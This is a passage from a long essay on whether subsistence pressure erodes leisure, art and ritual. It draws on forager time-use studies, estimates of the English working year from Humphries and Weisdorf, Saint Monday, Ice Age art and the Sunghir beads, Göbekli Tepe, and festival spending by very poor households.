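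Some of that leisure was surely spent recovering from work. In MIT Sloan's *study shows greater market integration linked to more working hours men*, Bhui suggests that men with physically hard jobs may work fewer hours because the jobs wear them out. Among the Agta, at least one other adult was close by for 72 per cent of adult leisure time. This suggests that people spent much of their leisure socialising, although they may have been near others partly because it is hard to be alone in a small camp.

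Foragers could probably have got more food by working during at least some of their free time. An average hour of subsistence work brought in 729 kilocalories across the foraging societies for which Kraft and colleagues had figures. For Hadza men, an hour of work burned only about 100 kilocalories more than sitting still, so the average hour brought in several times the extra energy it used. The hours people skipped were probably worse than average, since sensible hunters go out when the hunting is good, but returns would have to fall very far before an extra hour brought in less energy than it used. Heat, injury and the risk of emptying the nearby land could still have been good reasons to stop.

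Wild orangutans, gorillas and chimpanzees spend seven to eight hours a day on subsistence, well above the human average, so selection over the past two million years did not leave people with less free time than other apes. Humans are also the only primates that can take a day off, because others will share food with them. Kraft and colleagues think that hunting and gathering saved our ancestors time, and that they used it to talk, learn, make things and hold rituals, which improved their ways of getting food. They argue for this link between leisure and learning but did not measure it.

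### Farming and markets

If farmers had less leisure than the foragers they replaced, as Hanson says, that would be some evidence for strong erosion. The studies seem to disagree. Kraft and colleagues found that foragers spent 4.5 hours a day on subsistence and horticulturalists, who grow crops in small gardens, spent 4.1, which was not a significant difference. Dyble and colleagues found that the Agta had less leisure as they did more farm work.

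The type of farming probably explains much of the conflict. Ross Sackett's 1996 thesis compiled time studies from many societies, and later writers usually quote him as finding about 6.5 hours of work a day among foragers and gardeners, and 8.8 among intensive farmers and industrial workers. Kraft and colleagues sampled gardeners, whereas the Agta mostly worked in wet rice fields, which can produce up to three crops a year with enough labor for planting, weeding and harvesting.

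Comparing Agta camps with one another avoids many of the differences between peoples in places as far apart as Bolivia and Tanzania. In some camps all outside work was foraging, while in others farm labour and similar jobs made up as much as 80 per cent of it. Dyble and colleagues fitted a trend in which people in the camps with the most non-foraging work had less leisure than those in camps with none, by about 15 percentage points of daylight, or some 12 hours a week. The difference was about 22 points for women and about 7 points for men, though the result for men could have been chance.

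The overall trend is based on only ten camps, so its true size could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about twice the estimate. The observers also came in the dry season, when fishing was easy. The foragers sold or traded about half their fish and meat, mostly to farmers. A kilogram of meat was exchanged for about 1.4 kilograms of rice, which has some two and a half times as many calories as the meat. Foraging left them more free time partly because they could trade with farmers for rice.

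Dyble and colleagues mention that more settled and agricultural Agta camps had more births, worse health and more child deaths. If the extra births outnumbered the extra deaths, the harder-working camps would grow faster even though their members had less leisure and worse health. This would be a small example of what Alexander describes. But the study didn't track population growth, and Agta women took up farm work through contact with existing farmers, so the study can't show that selection caused the change.

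Gardeners produced more than twice as much food as foragers in about the same working time. Tsimane gardeners averaged nine children per woman, compared with six for Hadza foragers. A population can therefore use an improvement in technology to raise more children without gaining or losing leisure, as the Malthusian model predicts.

Market work seems to affect men's hours more than women's. Bhui and colleagues estimated that a man who did only commercial work, such as wage labour or growing crops for sale, worked about 55 hours a week, ten more than a man who did none. Women worked about as long in either case. The pattern was much the same when fourteen industrialised countries were added. But few people in the small societies worked mainly for the market, and the link between commerce and longer hours is only a correlation, which may arise because ambitious men look for wage work. The Efe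 of central Africa, the nearest to full-time foragers in the sample, worked the second-fewest hours of all the groups.

### How historians count Europe's working days

Nobody made spot checks in medieval Europe. Most research on its working year concerns England, where the records are unusually good. Many wage histories assume that labourers worked 250 days a year, as do the welfare ratios described earlier. That is a five-day week with two weeks off, which fits a modern office job but perhaps not medieval labour. If the true number was 150, the labourers were both poorer and less busy than the ratios imply.

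Before the Reformation, the church calendar in England limited work to about 270 days a year. People were supposed to rest on Sundays and on feast days, which numbered 40 to 50 depending on the parish. Some feasts fell on Sundays. The calendar does not show whether people kept every feast, or whether they had work on the other days.

Building accounts are more direct, since a clerk recorded who had earned a day's pay. Stephenson (2019), in *How many days a year did people work in England*, examined the question in relation to the building of St Paul's Cathedral. But a mason who is missing from such accounts for a month may have been ill, out of work or working on another site across town. Campop (2025), a Cambridge group that studies population history, complains that historians have made surprisingly little progress with workplace records.

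Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages*, estimated how many days English labourers worked each year by comparing two kinds of pay. Some labourers were paid by the day, and others served one employer for a year in return for cash, food and lodging. If men could move freely between the two, both should have paid about the same over a year, because otherwise men would have switched to the better-paid work. The number of days a day labourer worked is therefore roughly a servant's annual pay, including food and lodging, divided by the daily wage.

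They collected 6,800 annual payments made between 1260 and 1850. To these they added the cost of board, which they took to be the price of a respectability basket for one man. In the 1450s, a servant received 247 pence in cash and board worth 237 pence, 484 pence in all. A day labourer earned 3.77 pence a day. Dividing 484 by 3.77 gives 128 days. The same calculation for other decades, using their figures, gives these results:

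| Decade | Servant's cash (pence a year) | Board (pence a year) | Labourer's daily wage (pence) | Days implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1300s | 53 | 222 | 1.32 | 208 |
| 1370s | 78 | 237 | 3.14 | 100 |
| 1450s | 247 | 237 | 3.77 | 128 |
| 1550s | 502 | 525 | 5.40 | 190 |
| 1620s | 589 | 1,032 | 8.32 | 195 |
| 1700s | 1,180 | 1,146 | 9.75 | 239 |
| 1770s | 2,320 | 1,427 | 12.36 | 303 |
| 1840s | 5,387 | 1,901 | 20.65 | 353 |

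The last figure can't be a labourer's true working year, because a year has only 313 days besides Sundays. It may be too high because Humphries and Weisdorf had only 20 annual payments for that decade, or because servants who fed animals seven days a week were paid more for it. Either way, the method can be wrong by dozens of days.

The figure for the 1450s also depends on the value of the servant's board. If it was worth only a bare-bones basket, the figure falls from 128 days to 89. Humphries and Weisdorf checked their assumption against payments with a recorded value, mostly in grain, which imply 146 days for that decade. Day labourers may also have earned more over the year than servants, because labour was scarce after the Black Death and they were better placed to bargain. If they earned about a fifth more, as Humphries and Weisdorf suppose in one of their checks, the figure is about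 153 days.

Campop's more basic objection is that the method makes people appear to work more in expensive years, because daily wages changed more slowly than prices. The implied working year rises from 133 days in the 1580s to 161 in the 1590s, a decade of terrible harvests. If board had still cost what it did in the 1580s, the figure for the 1590s would have been 130, so the whole increase comes from the price of the basket.

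Campop goes further and says the approach implies a constant standard of living. That is too harsh on Humphries and Weisdorf, who measure the cash part of the servant's pay independently, and by the 1770s cash was more than 60 per cent of the total. The criticism better fits a different method, used by Allen and Weisdorf (2010) in *Was there an 'industrious revolution' before the industrial revolution*. They fixed the goods and calculated how many days a labourer had to work to buy them. They did not claim that he worked exactly that long, but compared the result with independent estimates of the working year to see whether people were working out of need or had something left over.

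Historians' closest equivalent to a spot check comes from criminal trials. Witnesses often mentioned what they had been doing when they saw the crime, and Hans-Joachim Voth collected these remarks from London's courts. If a man said he was at his bench when a thief ran past at ten on a Tuesday, that counts as one observation of work. Crimes do not happen at random times, and witnesses were not a representative sample of the population, but they had little reason to lie about being at work. According to Bhui and colleagues, Voth estimated that London men worked about 2,300 hours a year before the Industrial Revolution and 3,300 by the end of it. The later figure, more than 60 hours a week, is well above any average in the table of small societies.

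For medieval England, Humphries and Weisdorf cite one independent estimate of 165 working days a year, and accounts from 1361–62 in which employers paid a full year's salary for 21 weeks' work, or 105 to 126 days. For the Industrial Revolution they cite 330 days, based on Voth. Estimates for the century after the Black Death range from about 100 days to the conventional 250, and those for the late eighteenth century from 250 to 330. The number of days worked is very uncertain, particularly for the Middle Ages. We can be more confident that the working year got longer, because the pay ratios and the court records, which have different faults, both show a large increase in the eighteenth century.

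### The end of feast days and Saint Monday

In 1536 the English Church, newly under Henry VIII, abolished most of the feasts that fell during the harvest, on the grounds that so many holy days encouraged idleness and let crops spoil. An Act of 1552 limited the list to Sundays and 27 other days, and let people work even on those during the harvest or when necessary. This raised the number of permitted working days from about 270 to nearly 290.

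In 1647 Parliament, then under strong Puritan influence, went further and abolished Christmas, Easter and Whitsun. It gave servants and apprentices the second Tuesday of every month off instead, accepting that workers still needed some free time. The old feasts returned with the monarchy in 1660. Catholic authorities also cut holidays. Pope Urban VIII shortened the list for the whole Church in 1642, and Maria Theresa removed more in the Austrian lands in the 18th century.

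How much extra work followed the cut in feast days depends on which estimate of the working year is right. If labourers worked 250 days, the medieval calendar left them little room to do more, and removing twenty feasts could have increased their work considerably. If they worked 128, they were already idle on more than half the days the Church allowed them to work, so removing a feast would have taken away a celebration without necessarily adding a day's work.

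Saint Monday was the joking name for the habit, common among artisans paid by the piece, of taking Monday off to drink, play or recover from Sunday. They often made up for it by working very long days towards the end of the week. Employers hated the custom, but a weaver or cutler who controlled his own tools could keep it as long as he was willing to earn less.

Voth found that Londoners were noticeably less likely to be working on Mondays in the middle of the eighteenth century, and that by 1800 the difference had largely gone. He attributes most of the longer working year to the loss of Saint Monday and the remaining holy days. This is plausible, since an extra 1,000 hours is about 91 days of 11 hours each, and Mondays could supply 52 of them. The historian Douglas Reid found that Saint Monday lasted well into the nineteenth century in Birmingham. It faded there as steam-powered workshops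 spread and employers began to offer a free Saturday afternoon, which was shorter than the irregular Monday holiday but came every week.

### Why the working year grew

Religious policy is the weakest explanation for the whole increase. The Reformation made it legal to work on more days, but most of the growth in the English figures came later. Catholic governments also wanted fewer saints' days, though they had no objection to venerating saints. They acted partly because they thought idle days made their countries poorer. This is closer to the competition Dafoe describes, in which a ruler under pressure gives something up, than to the example of the rats.

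Employers tried to get more work out of people. After the Black Death, landowners used labour laws to push workers into yearlong contracts, though many preferred to work by the day. The historian E. P. Thompson argued in the 1960s that factory owners later used clocks, bells and fines to make irregular workers punctual. But such pressure works best on people who have no other way to make a living. Humphries and Weisdorf suggest that the working year may have grown longer partly because people lost alternatives to wage labour and bargaining power changed.

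The economic historian Jan de Vries has the most cheerful explanation. In his "industrious revolution", people chose to work longer, without being forced, because there were new things to buy. Once shops sold goods that a labourer wanted and could afford, he could picture what he would miss out on by not working on a Monday.

Real yearly income should rise if families work more to buy new goods, and fall if they work more because they are getting poorer. Humphries and Weisdorf's figures for the 1450s to the 1620s seem to show people working more out of need. The implied working year grew by half, but a man's real yearly income fell by almost a quarter. From the 1700s to the 1770s, the figures look more like de Vries's account, in which people worked more to buy new goods. A day's wage bought about the same as before, but the implied working year grew by 27 per cent and real yearly income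 by 29 per cent.

Rising consumption does not prove, however, that people worked longer so they could buy more. A man who has lost the common land where he grazed a cow may work every day he can because he needs the money, and still spend some of it on tea. Allen and Weisdorf found two periods of longer work among rural labourers and attributed both to hardship. They thought a consumer revolution was possible only in the towns. Eight years later, Humphries and Weisdorf reached a more optimistic view, but even on their figures a labourer in the 1770s earned only 2.6 respectability baskets a year, while a couple with three children needed 3.25. He could have been richer than his grandfather and still short of money. Voth points to another source of need, the growing number of children each worker had to support, and population growth makes that hard to dismiss. Humphries and Weisdorf themselves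 say that whether the longer work was voluntary or imposed is "the key unanswered question".

### Did pressure reduce leisure?

The best test in this record is the fall and recovery of England's population after 1300. The implied working year fell and rose with it, from 208 days in the 1300s to 100 in the 1370s and back up to 195 in the 1620s. When land became plentiful, people seem to have taken much of the gain as free time, which they lost again as the population recovered.

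This fits a milder version of the second prediction, that leisure declines as people approach the limit. It also suggests that the cause was poverty rather than selection. If families without a taste for leisure had replaced the others before 1300, their descendants would not have stopped work so readily once they could afford to. But part of the swing comes from the method itself. Before the plague, board made up about four-fifths of a servant's pay, so any fall in real daily wages raised the estimated number of days worked.

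After about 1650 the relationship no longer holds. People worked longer even as their incomes rose, which pressure on subsistence alone can't explain. Bhui and colleagues note that hours in industrial countries have since fallen for more than a century, so working time may rise and then fall as economies develop. Firms and states kept competing while hours fell. None of the studies of foragers measured competition. They show that people in many poor societies had free time and that intensive farming often reduced it, but not whether the groups with the least free time were displacing the others.

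### Rest or lack of work

Some medieval servants and labourers had their own land and may have worked on it on days when they earned no wages. Counting only paid work repeats Lee's original mistake of counting only time spent getting food. The English figures also leave out women's work. In the eight small societies, women worked longer than men unless the men worked mainly for the market.

In the century after the Black Death, workers probably chose many of their idle days. The laws against leaving a job suggest that employers wanted more labour than people would sell. The historian Christopher Dyer thinks that workers aimed to earn a certain amount of cash or goods and stopped when they had it. Alexander Chayanov described something similar among Russian peasant families in the early twentieth century, who had limited wants and a great deal of unused time. But some idle days were probably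 not a choice, since even in a labour shortage farms needed far fewer workers in January than in August.

The cost of bare survival lets us compare good and bad decades. In the 1450s, a labourer could buy bare-bones baskets for a family of five with about 75 days' wages. If he worked 128 days, he earned well over what his family needed to survive, then stopped with more than half the permitted working days left. That is hard to reconcile with the rats, who would have kept working and raised more children.

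In the 1590s, the same baskets cost about 175 days' wages, and the implied working year was 161 days, so a father's pay no longer covered even the poorest diet. Yet the calendar by then had more than 280 working days, and few people would choose to rest for over a hundred of them while their children went hungry. He probably spent some of those days on a garden or a neighbour's field, and he may have worked more days than the method implies. On the rest, most likely nobody would hire him.

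## Art, ritual, storytelling and care among foragers

A count of free hours does not show how people used them, or whether people also gave up food and working time for art, ritual or the care of a sick relative. Among foragers, these activities ranged from talk, which took almost no resources, to beadwork that took thousands of hours. The more demanding activities are the better test of strong erosion, because nobody gains an advantage by giving up a habit that requires no food or working time.

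### Talk by day and by firelight

In 1974, when the Ju/'hoansi still lived largely by foraging and close to subsistence income, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner took notes on 174 of their conversations at two camps in Botswana. Each conversation lasted 20 to 30 minutes and involved about five or more adults, according to Live Science's *Campfire Tales Served as Early Human Social Media*. Wiessner sorted the conversations by topic and, in *Embers of society* (2014), compared daytime talk with talk around the fire at night. On later visits she also recorded 68 firelight stories.

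The Los Angeles Times (2014) gives the daytime results, and The Namibian's *When Bushmen sit around a fire, what do they talk about?* gives those for the night:

| Main topic | By day (122 conversations) | By firelight (52 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, criticism and gossip | 34% | 7% |
| Economic matters, such as hunting plans | 31% | 4% |
| Stories | 6% | 81% |

Joking made up another 16 per cent of the daytime conversations. The night sample is small, and the same people probably took part in many of them, but a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to put down to chance. According to the website Peaceful Societies, Wiessner also checked the literature on 60 hunter-gatherer societies and found that night was the main time for imagining the supernatural.

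However, the stories are weak evidence against erosion because people gave up so little to tell them. Wiessner herself stresses that firelight gave people extra hours that did not compete with getting food. Even under the competition Alexander describes, rats that couldn't forage after dark could tell stories then and lose only sleep.

Many foragers avoided telling stories in daylight. Peoples across North America, including the Crow, the Klamath and the Koyukon, kept their stories for winter nights. *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* suggests they did this because telling stories by day would have taken time from getting food, especially in summer. If so, the need for food affected when people told stories but did not stop them.

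Ritual can interfere with hunting more than conversation does. Ju/'hoansi trance healing brought together a whole band or several bands to heal the sick and mend quarrels, according to Live Science's *Image Gallery*. If a ceremony ran until dawn, the dancers could miss part of the next day's hunting. Wiessner's figures cover only conversation, so they do not measure how often this happened.

### Painted caves

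The oldest known rock art is a faint hand stencil on Muna, an island off Sulawesi in Indonesia. Someone pressed a hand to the cave wall and blew pigment around it. Griffith University, whose researchers helped date it, announced in January 2026 that it was at least 67,800 years old. A stencil nearby is about 60,900 years old, according to Scientific American's *Oldest cave art ever found discovered in Indonesia*. Smithsonian magazine notes that researchers aren't certain which human species made the older stencil.

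The oldest known picture of people or animals is also in Sulawesi, in the cave of Leang Karampuang. It shows at least three human-like figures around a large pig. In *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago*, Oktaviana, Joannes-Boyau and colleagues (2024) dated it to at least 51,200 years ago. They also raised the minimum age of a possible hunting scene in another cave from 43,900 to 48,000 years.

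These are minimum ages because the researchers date the mineral crust on top of the paint. Water running over limestone leaves thin layers of calcite, which contain a little uranium but almost no thorium, since thorium hardly dissolves in water. The uranium then slowly decays into thorium-230. In the simplest case, where a crust starts with no thorium and its two main uranium isotopes are equally radioactive, the age follows from one equation:

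R = 1 − e^(−t/109,000)

Here t is the age of the crust in years, and R is the radioactivity of its thorium-230 divided by that of its uranium-238. After 51,200 years, R is about 0.37. Laboratories also measure uranium-234 and correct for the simplifications.

The paint must be older than any crust that formed over it, and could be much older. Oktaviana and colleagues dated four pieces of crust from the scene at Leang Karampuang and got minimum ages of 18,700, 31,900, 44,000 and 51,200 years, although all four covered parts of one composition. If only the youngest crust had survived, the scene would seem more than 30,000 years younger. The oldest crust was dated to 53,500 years, plus or minus 2,300, and the researchers used the lower end of that range as the minimum age.

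Some errors make paint look too old. If a crust 51,200 years old had recently lost a quarter of its uranium, R would rise to about 0.5 and the crust would appear about 75,000 years old. Dirt can also make the crust look older, because it adds thorium from elsewhere. A carelessly taken sample may also include rock that predates the painting. Critics have questioned the dating of a Spanish hand stencil said to be at least 64,800 years old and therefore made by Neanderthals.

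To avoid these errors, Oktaviana and colleagues cut through each crust and scanned it with a laser that sampled spots 0.044 millimetres wide. This let them find the layer nearest the paint and avoid damaged areas. In one sample, a damaged area gave an age of 38,400 years, while undamaged crust next to the paint gave 28,300 years. They also took three readings from every crust and checked that the ages did not increase towards the surface, as they would if uranium had leaked out.

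How long the art lasted matters more to the question of erosion than when it began. *Skeletal remains of a Pleistocene modern human (Homo sapiens) from Sulawesi* reports that people in the same part of Sulawesi made hand stencils until about 27,000 to 23,000 years ago, around 1,000 generations after the pig was painted at Leang Karampuang. If people who made no art had the starting share and 1 per cent advantage used in the earlier rat example, they would by then have outnumbered artists by about 200 to 1.

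A few artists could have made all the surviving stencils, though, and during the long gaps between dated works, one people could have replaced another, or the art could have died out and begun again. The long record still fits poorly with a steady advantage for people who made no art. But because a stencil takes only minutes to make, the record is weak evidence about whether art that took more time or resources could have lasted as long.

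### The beads at Sunghir

The work that went into ornaments is easier to estimate, because researchers can make copies and time themselves. The most lavish known Ice Age ornaments come from Sunghir, a site near the Russian city of Vladimir. Trinkaus and Buzhilova (2018), in *Diversity and differential disposal of the dead at Sunghir*, describe its graves, which are about 34,000 years old. One contained a man of about 40 with some 3,000 mammoth-ivory beads. In another, two children of about 10 and 12 lay head to head, with roughly 5,400 and 5,000 beads respectively. The older child also had a belt of more than 250 fox canines, which would have come from at least 63 foxes.

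The usual estimate of the labour comes from the archaeologist Randall White. His original web page is no longer online, but a hobbyist's site, Don's Maps' *Sungir*, reproduces it. According to White, each bead took more than an hour to make in experiments. This puts the man's beads at more than 3,000 hours and each child's at more than 5,000.

White (1992), in *Beyond art*, found that people at French sites made ivory beads 32,000 to 33,000 years ago by carving a thin rod, cutting it into short pieces, thinning one end of each piece, gouging a hole and grinding the bead into shape. The makers at Sunghir also scored the faces of each blank so that the beads would interlock on a string. Khlopachev, Gavrilov and colleagues (2025), in *Ivory Bead Ornaments from the Sungir Paleolithic Site*, identified eight types of bead, which people strung in patterns or in order of size. Much of the effort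 therefore went into how the beads looked together.

At an hour each, the 13,400 beads would have taken one person four and a half years of eight-hour days without a break. Ten people working an hour a day could have finished them in less than four years. Spending those hours getting food, at the average return Kraft and colleagues found among foragers, would have fed one person for nearly 13 years. But this overstates how much food people gave up if they carved on winter evenings, when they could not have hunted.

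The estimated hours may also be too high, because experienced carvers working in batches could have been faster than modern experimenters, the children's beads were only two-thirds the size of the man's, and the counts include fragments. But even half the estimate is more than 6,000 hours of work.

Most of this work was probably for the living. In Live Science's *Photos*, Trinkaus suggests that people at Sunghir wore beaded clothes all the time, and excavators have found clusters of beads, apparently from discarded clothing, where people lived. According to Stone Pages, some of the ornaments in the graves show long wear, while others look hurriedly made for the burial. The mourners therefore did not have to spend thousands of hours on this work after each death, but they gave up clothes that others could have worn, or beads they could have reused on new ones.

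They also buried 16 ivory spears with the children, the longest almost two and a half metres. Trinkaus and Buzhilova regard the spears as important hunting weapons and say that no other grave of the period contains pristine equipment of this kind. White doubted that the large ones were usable, since one weighs more than 20 kilograms. Depending on who is right, the mourners gave up weapons that could have brought in food, or people had put scarce skill into weapons too heavy to hunt with.

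Sunghir also has some direct evidence of hardship. Both children had several defects in their tooth enamel, a sign that illness or hunger had repeatedly interrupted their growth. Archaeology magazine's *Scholars Analyze Russia's Sunghir Burials* describes this as nutritional stress. Enamel forms in childhood, so the defects date from earlier in the children's lives and don't show that the whole group was hungry when it made the beads. People lived at the site during a slightly milder phase of the Ice Age, and Don's Maps quotes a suggestion that migrating mammoths supplied a yearly glut of meat.

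Sunghir is also exceptional. The next-richest burials of the period have 600 to 700 beads, about an eighth as many as were buried with either child at Sunghir. The Sunghir graves show how much labour foragers could put into ornament, but they are a poor guide to what most groups did.

### Feeding and caring for others

Foragers also gave time and food to one another. *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* reports that Ju/'hoansi stories often concern sharing, marriage and relations with in-laws. Much of the giving probably benefited the giver, because a hunter who shares meat today can eat someone else's tomorrow. Long care for a person who may never be able to return the help is harder to explain this way.

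The older child at Sunghir may have received such care. His muscle attachments were slight and his teeth had almost no wear, although people of the time usually wore their teeth down quickly. Trinkaus told a reporter that the boy seemed to have been bedridden and that others may have fed him soft food such as porridge. In their paper, Trinkaus and Buzhilova are more cautious. They write that the boy looks healthy at first sight and that the cause of his death is unknown. The younger child had short, bowed thighbones, but his other bones were strong, so he was evidently active and may have contributed a good deal.

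Burial 9 at Man Bac in northern Vietnam, from roughly 4,000 years ago, is a clearer case of care. The man buried there had fused neck vertebrae and lived for years with severe paralysis. He could hardly have moved around or fed himself without help. But his community kept pigs as well as hunting and fishing, so the burial is not clear evidence of care among foragers.

A disabled person's survival does not by itself prove that their care was a heavy burden on the group. Someone who can't walk may still be able to mind children, make tools or tell people where to find water. Feeding one person would also have taken little work from each member of a group. At the average return for foragers, 2,100 kilocalories a day takes about three hours of work, or 17 minutes each for ten adults. Washing, feeding and carrying a paralysed person could take far longer, especially in a group that often moved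 camp, but we can't measure that time from bones.

The sample is also biased towards successful care, because disabled people whose families abandoned them usually died sooner and may have had no grave. Trinkaus and Buzhilova note that a third of the well-preserved burials from around the time of Sunghir had marked abnormalities. Perhaps many people were unhealthy, or communities gave unusual people special burials. Neither explanation shows how many of these people received long-term care.

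### Who built Göbekli Tepe

The largest monuments often credited to foragers are at Göbekli Tepe, on a high ridge in south-eastern Turkey. From about the tenth millennium BC, people there cut T-shaped pillars from limestone, carved many of them with animals, and set them in large, roughly oval buildings. The excavation's director, Klaus Schmidt, believed hunter-gatherers came from a wide area to build temples at a site where nobody lived. He thought each large pillar took hundreds of workers.

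Dietrich and Notroff make a similar case in *Beginning social complexity during the Early Neolithic of Upper Mesopotamia*. They say that the central pillars in one building weigh 10 tonnes each, and that the work probably needed more people than a single band could supply. In their view, organisers attracted workers with feasts of wild game, and others may have fed the skilled carvers for part of the year. Devoting this much food and labour to ceremony would be hard to reconcile with life at the edge of survival.

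The archaeologist Banning has disputed much of this since 2011. Using standard engineering formulas, he calculated that a team of fewer than 20 adults could have dragged any pillar but the largest across the ground without rollers. He later learned that he had overestimated the weights by as much as 20 per cent. Schmidt's supporters had relied on a comparison with Easter Island, where the explorer Thor Heyerdahl first used teams of 180 to 700 people to raise statues. Heyerdahl later showed that 16 to 18 men could do it with traditional methods.

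Banning's estimate is better supported than Schmidt's, but it covers only moving the pillars. People also had to quarry, carve and raise them, and they repeatedly rebuilt the buildings. Without an estimate of how long all this took, we can't calculate the total labor, because twenty villagers could have worked for a few weeks in a slack season or for much of their lives.

It is also uncertain whether the builders were foragers. Researchers have found small houses, hearths and rubbish from daily life, and members of the excavation team now accept that some people lived there. The site has more than 7,000 grinding tools and thousands of sickle blades. Microscopic plant remains may include domesticated wheat and barley, though Banning says this evidence is not conclusive. He argues that a strict division between foragers and farmers is misleading here, because early villagers combined hunting,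 gathering, tending crops and managing animals for many centuries.

Nothing at the site shows that its builders were short of food. Animal bones are plentiful, and the climate was wetter than it is today. In Archaeology magazine's *Last Stand of the Hunter-Gatherers?*, Lee Clare, who took over the excavation after Schmidt's death, interprets the monuments as an attempt to hold on to a disappearing way of life. If he is right, people threatened by a rival way of life put more into ritual, the opposite of what strong erosion predicts, though they did not save their old way of life. But his interpretation is based on carvings and buildings, and no one has measured whether ritual increased as farming spread.

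### Hard times and missing evidence

People in harsh surroundings are not necessarily poor, since in the Malthusian model bad land eventually lowers population rather than income per head. Wisher describes the Magdalenian people of Ice Age Europe, who lived about 20,000 to 13,500 years ago, as small, scattered groups in a frozen, dry landscape. They nevertheless made cave paintings, portable art and beads. They may have had plenty of game per head because there were so few of them, and the climate was slowly improving.

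Art made while conditions were getting worse would be better evidence, because a population takes time to shrink and its members are poorer until it does. Leang Bulu Bettue, an excavated cave in Sulawesi, may not provide such evidence. *Betel nut sucking is the earliest recorded evidence for the habitual use of a neuroactive plant drug* reports that the cave's richest layers date from around the coldest part of the last Ice Age and contain portable art and ornaments. But a global cold period may not have caused hunger on a tropical island, and the layers may be rich simply because more people used the cave.

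The surviving art is also a poor sample of what people made. More than 300 caves and shelters in one district of Sulawesi contain rock art, but *The effects of climate change on the Pleistocene rock art of Sulawesi* reports that the Ice Age paintings survive only on older, hardened surfaces. *Into the Past* (Ross, Westaway and colleagues, 2016) reports that the age of Australian rock art is uncertain mainly because the art is hard to date. Songs, dances and most wooden objects leave no trace. A period with no known art may have had none, or its art may have rotted or not yet been dated.

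Unlike a single rich grave, a large cemetery can show how common a practice was. At Yuzhniy Oleniy Ostrov in north-western Russia, more than half of 177 burials from the late Mesolithic, before farming reached the region, had ornaments made of elk teeth. *Rattling Noise Made by Prehistoric Ornaments Investigated* (Archaeology magazine, 2021) describes a test of what such ornaments were for. The archaeologist Riitta Rainio and the artist Juha Valkeapää danced for six hours wearing elk teeth sewn in rows on an apron, and researchers then compared the marks left by the rattling with wear on teeth from four of the graves. The marks matched, which suggests that the dead had danced in their ornaments, perhaps for years. To learn whether hardship reduced the dancing, researchers would need to compare burials from good and bad times.

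## Festivals, ceremonies and religious building among farmers

It is easier to estimate how much farmers devoted to ceremonies than how much foragers did, because farmers stored, sold and paid rent on their crops. In *Peasants* (1966), the anthropologist Eric Wolf divided a peasant family's harvest by use. The family needs some of it for food. Another part, which Wolf called the replacement fund, goes to seed, animal feed and repairs to tools and the roof. If someone else controls the land, some of the harvest goes to that person as rent. The family also sets aside a ceremonial fund for social and ritual duties, such as weddings, funerals and the feast of the village saint.

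A farming family's food, seed, animal feed, rent and ceremonies all come out of the same harvest. In an invented example, a family harvests 100 sacks of grain, eats 50, keeps 25 for seed and animals, pays 20 in rent and has 5 left for ceremonies such as a wedding. If the landlord raises the rent to 25 sacks, or hail ruins 5, the family must work more, eat less or call off the wedding. Strong erosion predicts that families who can barely cover their other needs will have no ceremonial fund.

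### What very poor households spend

The best figures on household spending come from the present day. In *The Economic Lives of the Poor*, Banerjee and Duflo (2007) used surveys from 13 countries to describe people who lived on less than $1.08 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. One survey, which they ran with colleagues in 2002 and 2003, covered 100 hamlets in Udaipur, a poor district of Rajasthan in India. Over 99 per cent of the extremely poor households there had spent money on a wedding, a funeral or a religious festival in the previous year. The median household spent 10 per cent of its annual budget on these events.

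Of the 13 surveys, Udaipur's recorded the highest festival spending. In South Africa, 90 per cent of extremely poor households spent something on festivals, and in Pakistan, Indonesia and Côte d'Ivoire more than half did. In Pakistan, however, the amount was only 3.3 per cent of the budget. Few households in Panama, Guatemala and Nicaragua spent much. Part of the gap arises because the Udaipur survey counted food bought for festivals as festival spending, while most of the others did not.

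Banerjee and Duflo calculate that a typical poor household in Udaipur could have spent up to 30 per cent more on food if it had given up festivals, alcohol and tobacco. The actual gain would have been smaller, because some of the festival money already went on food. When extremely poor people did spend more on food, about half of the increase went on tastier, more expensive food rather than a larger quantity.

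Other Indian figures are similar or higher. Rao (2001) reports in *Celebrations as Social Investments* that festivals take more than 15 per cent of a household's yearly spending in rural India. *Socioeconomic determinants of nutritional status among 'Baiga' tribal children* describes households in Madhya Pradesh that earned 2,000 to 5,000 rupees a month and spent 4,000 to 5,000 a year on festivals, rituals and other occasional costs, which would be between 7 and 21 per cent of their income. But they also reported spending more each month than they earned, so they probably understated their income, in which case the true share would be lower.

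These people are all poor, but they live in growing economies and are not a Malthusian population. Indians spent 70 per cent of their budgets on food in 1983 and 62 per cent by 1999–2000, and in that time they almost stopped buying millet, the cheapest grain. Vaccines and food aid also make a family that overspends on a wedding less likely to lose a child. The surveys therefore show that people will hold ceremonies while they are short of food, but not what would happen to them if they did so at subsistence income for twenty generations.

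Some families eat less in order to celebrate. For *An exploration of cultural influencing factors on dietary diversity in Malagasy children*, researchers asked people in highland Madagascar about days such as Christmas, Independence Day and weddings, when a proper meal needs meat. In Ibity and Ankazomiriotra, most people said they ate less food, and less variety, on the days before and after the event. In about half of those families, this affected the children too. Several women in a third place, Behenjy, reported no such effect. The families who cut back took their ceremonial fund out of their own meals, though a few lean days may do a child no lasting harm.

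These families may not have had much choice. Rao studied three villages in southern India and found that neither the fun of a festival nor a wish to contribute to a public event could explain how much people spent. In *Poverty and Public Celebrations in Rural India* (2001), he argues that families use celebrations partly to maintain their reputation and ties of obligation, and partly to compete for status. Bloch, Rao and Desai (2004), in *Wedding Celebrations as Conspicuous Consumption*, reached a similar view of weddings after interviews in two villages in Karnataka. A grand celebration signals that the groom comes from a good family, which raises the standing of the bride's family.

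Competition for status within a village keeps ceremonies going, the opposite of its effect in the story of the rats. A father who holds a modest wedding saves grain but may lose face, so each family has a reason to spend at least as much as its neighbours. Rao considers the spending reasonable where it maintains ties that help people cope with poverty. Where it is merely a contest, it may only increase conspicuous consumption, according to the summary of the World Bank edition of his paper. In either case, some families give up food to hold the ceremonies.

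### Cathedrals and tithes

The most visible evidence from farmers who really were Malthusian is what they built. In *Church building and the economy during Europe's 'Age of the Cathedrals'*, Eltjo Buringh and his colleagues (2020) used the size and building history of major churches to estimate how much western Europeans built between 700 and 1500. Building increased greatly between the eleventh century and the thirteenth, fell in the fourteenth, and recovered in some regions in the fifteenth.

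The timing of the boom counts against strong erosion. It came as Europe's population was growing and land was running out, and by 1300 English labourers were paid much less than they would be after the Black Death. If art and ceremony decline as people approach the limit, church building should have peaked when land was plentiful.

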